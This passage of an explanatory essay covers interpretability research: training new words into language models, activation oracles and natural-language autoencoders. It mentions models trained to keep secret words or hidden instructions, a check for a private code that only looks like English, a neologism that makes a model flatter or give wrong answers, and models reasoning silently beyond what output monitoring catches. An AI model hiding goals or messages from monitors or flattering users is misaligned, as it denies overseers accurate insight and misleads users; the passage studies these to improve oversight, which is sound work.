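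This suggests an easier version of the challenge, in which people can get a correct explanation of any move or position they ask about, without having to hold all the knowledge at once. Another reply proposed compressing the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. The course could leave out details that hardly matter and use concepts the students already have. It would be easy to test, since the professionals should play better afterwards than colleagues who spent the year studying as usual.

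Even a perfect course wouldn't let human experts play like AlphaGo Zero. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900 Elo. AlphaGo Zero is far above that level when it uses search, but far below it when it relies on its network alone. If these ratings are comparable, the best professionals are stronger than the network alone, and a large part of the program's lead comes from examining far more positions before each move than a person can.

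## What can be done when no word exists for a concept?

The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were never given names for the ideas behind those moves, and chess may have no names for these ideas. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this problem is general because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. A word like "good" can therefore mean one thing to a person and another to a machine. They propose making new words, or neologisms, for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

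One argument for inventing a word is that familiar words can mislead researchers. In 2017, OpenAI found a single activation in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron." The name encourages people to assume that the activation responds to what they would call sentiment. A made-up name would remind them to check. The term "king safety" can mislead in the same way when applied to Stockfish's network, because the network rates the safety of kings differently than the old formula did.

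Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, if necessary at length, but think this would be too clumsy. Someone who had to describe a house every time she mentioned one would also have trouble coming up with "houseboat" or "courthouse." They also don't expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself as machines improve, because they think machines that surpass people will have more concepts that people lack. AlphaGo apparently had such a concept when it played its 37th move against Lee Sedol.

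A useful word also needs the right level of abstraction. People would hardly ever need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to nearly everything and so conveys very little. A complete list of AlphaZero's weights is too specific, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is too general. "Outpost" is in between, since it applies to many squares but rules out most of them.

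### Training a single word

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Hewitt and colleagues add one token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding:

1. Give the new token the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
2. Write requests that contain the new token.
3. Pair each request with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
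4. Adjust the embedding to make the first answer more likely relative to the second.

The rest of the model stays frozen, so its responses to prompts without the new word don't change. QUEEN's tokens for squares and pieces were also new words, but its builders trained them together with the connections to a chess network.

Let *r*⁺ be how much the log probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and *r*⁻ the same for the other answer. With *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), the loss is:

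*L* = −ln *σ*(*β*(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)) − ln *σ*(*βr*⁺)

The first term falls as the gap between the two answers grows, even if both answers become less likely. In early experiments both did become less likely, and the model's text broke down. The second term discourages this. *β* was 0.2, so if *r*⁺ drops from 0 to −5 and *r*⁻ drops from 0 to −15, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the second rises from 0.69 to 1.31 and the total goes up.

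The researchers first tried this with length, using a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words." On the test questions, the model never produced an answer of the requested length with "ensure", but it did so much more often with the new word. For example, its tiramisu recipe was the right length, while the original model's was 344 words too short. The new word made the model write more, but it didn't produce a good long recipe, since the longer version lists ladyfingers among the ingredients and never uses them.

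Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. To train it, the researchers had a stronger model produce several different answers to the same question. They tested it on a game in which the model guesses a number from 1 to 9. Independent random guesses would find the number 69 percent of the time within 10 tries and over 99 percent of the time within 40. The original model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its success rate was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses, close to the two in nine expected from guessing only those numbers. With the new word, its guesses were much more varied and it found the number far more often. The word was trained on general questions, so its effect had carried over to a new task.

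The team also made a word for the model's own concept of a good answer. Gemma graded seven of its answers to each question from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. By Gemma's own grading, its answers averaged 3.8 when prompts used the new word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, and 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not" good one. When asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, the model refused. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest grades, so the word did reveal something about what the model grades poorly. But the difference in grades is modest, and the ordinary word "good" might have worked about as well.

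### Asking the model what its word means

A model that can use a new word may also be able to explain it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with seven concepts and a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. They trained a new word for each concept, then asked the model for synonyms and asked it 12 open questions, such as what answers that fit the word are like. Gemini, a stronger model, condensed the replies to the questions into a description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the prompt with a synonym or the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way.

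The table shows what percentage of the distance between the model's usual answers and the training examples each version covered. A score above 100 percent means the answers showed the concept more strongly than the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
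| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Apart from the frequent use of "like," the descriptions did slightly better on average than the new words. This supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for these concepts. But the researchers chose concepts that English can already express, so the test was easy for descriptions.

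A description can also score well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to be unhelpful, make spelling mistakes or reply with a random string of characters. A random string is a wrong answer, but the description would give a person a poor idea of a confident factual error. Gemini may also have inferred some of the concepts from how Gemma wrote its replies instead of from what Gemma said about the word, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect for "like."

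Some of the synonyms worked even though a person would not expect them to. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut a Gemini model's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms." Google makes both models, so "lack" may not work this way for models from other companies.

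The researchers also trained a word for a concept that has no short English name, an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the request also required the answer to be short and contain numbers, the new words scored 0.48 and the examples scored 0.39. For short answers alone, the examples worked better. New words therefore seem most useful for concepts that a model can't easily learn from a few examples, but this experiment didn't compare them with a description of the concept.

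### Turning activations into text

Training a new word requires examples, so someone must be able to pick out answers that show the concept. Another approach is to train a language model to read a network's activations and describe in ordinary language what they encode. Researchers can then find things they hadn't thought to collect examples of.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the program adds an activation *v* from the original model to the copy's own activation *h*, scaled to the same size:

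*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The roughly one million training examples included yes-or-no questions about a text, questions about a model's instructions, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after a passage.

The researchers then tried the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, where the secret was an instruction hidden in code, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. The oracles generalized impressively, since they had never seen activations from such models in training, but they can't be trusted to find a secret when they miss the word about four times in five.

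Oracles can also give answers that sound informative but aren't. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also found cases where an oracle's stated confidence barely predicted whether it was right. The question may also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can make a plausible guess without using the activations.

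Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by not asking a question. One model writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and a second tries to rebuild *h* from *z* alone, producing *ĥ*(*z*). Training reduces the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖². The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of features. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

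The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, they referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model began writing in Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

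They also tested whether a description captures something the model uses. Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit," and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

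Two models that train together could develop a private code that only looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The second model could rebuild the activations almost as well from the altered descriptions, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the descriptions often contain false details. One description for a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes or recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

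The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical for describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

A missing concept is harder to notice than a false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that some of what activations encode may be impossible to put into words, and the 20 to 40 percent of the variation that their descriptions miss could include such concepts. It could also be unimportant detail, or information that the second model failed to rebuild. Even a concept that has a name can be missed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can express, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

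Such tools are nevertheless becoming more important, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. He worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, which makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use their descriptions to suggest explanations of a model's behavior, then check those explanations with other methods.

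### Can a person learn the new word?

After training, a new word's embedding contains what the model needs to use it, but a person sees only a label and has to learn its meaning some other way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can't yet do alone but can do with help, they argue that new words should name concepts within this range. A label won't help a learner who can't make the distinction it names, such as the one who encodes an outpost and an empty square as the same number.

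The experiments with new words tested only whether language models could use them. In the work on turning activations into text, the readers were also mostly other models. Two of the researchers read 186 descriptions to judge whether each showed that Claude suspected it was being tested, and they agreed with an automatic grader 97 percent of the time. But they only had to recognize a familiar idea in ordinary English.

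Neither of the closest tests with people taught them a new word for an unfamiliar concept. The novices who read the chick-sexing sheet could apply its rule to new pictures, but they already knew the words "round" and "flat". The grandmasters may have learned unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero's examples, but they had no words for them. To test whether a word helps, researchers could give two groups of strong players the same examples and tell only one group a made-up name for each concept. They could then ask both groups to choose moves and to identify new positions where each concept applies.

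Even a meaningless name might help the players in such a test by marking which examples belong together. They would still need enough examples, including some where the concept doesn't apply, to learn its limits.
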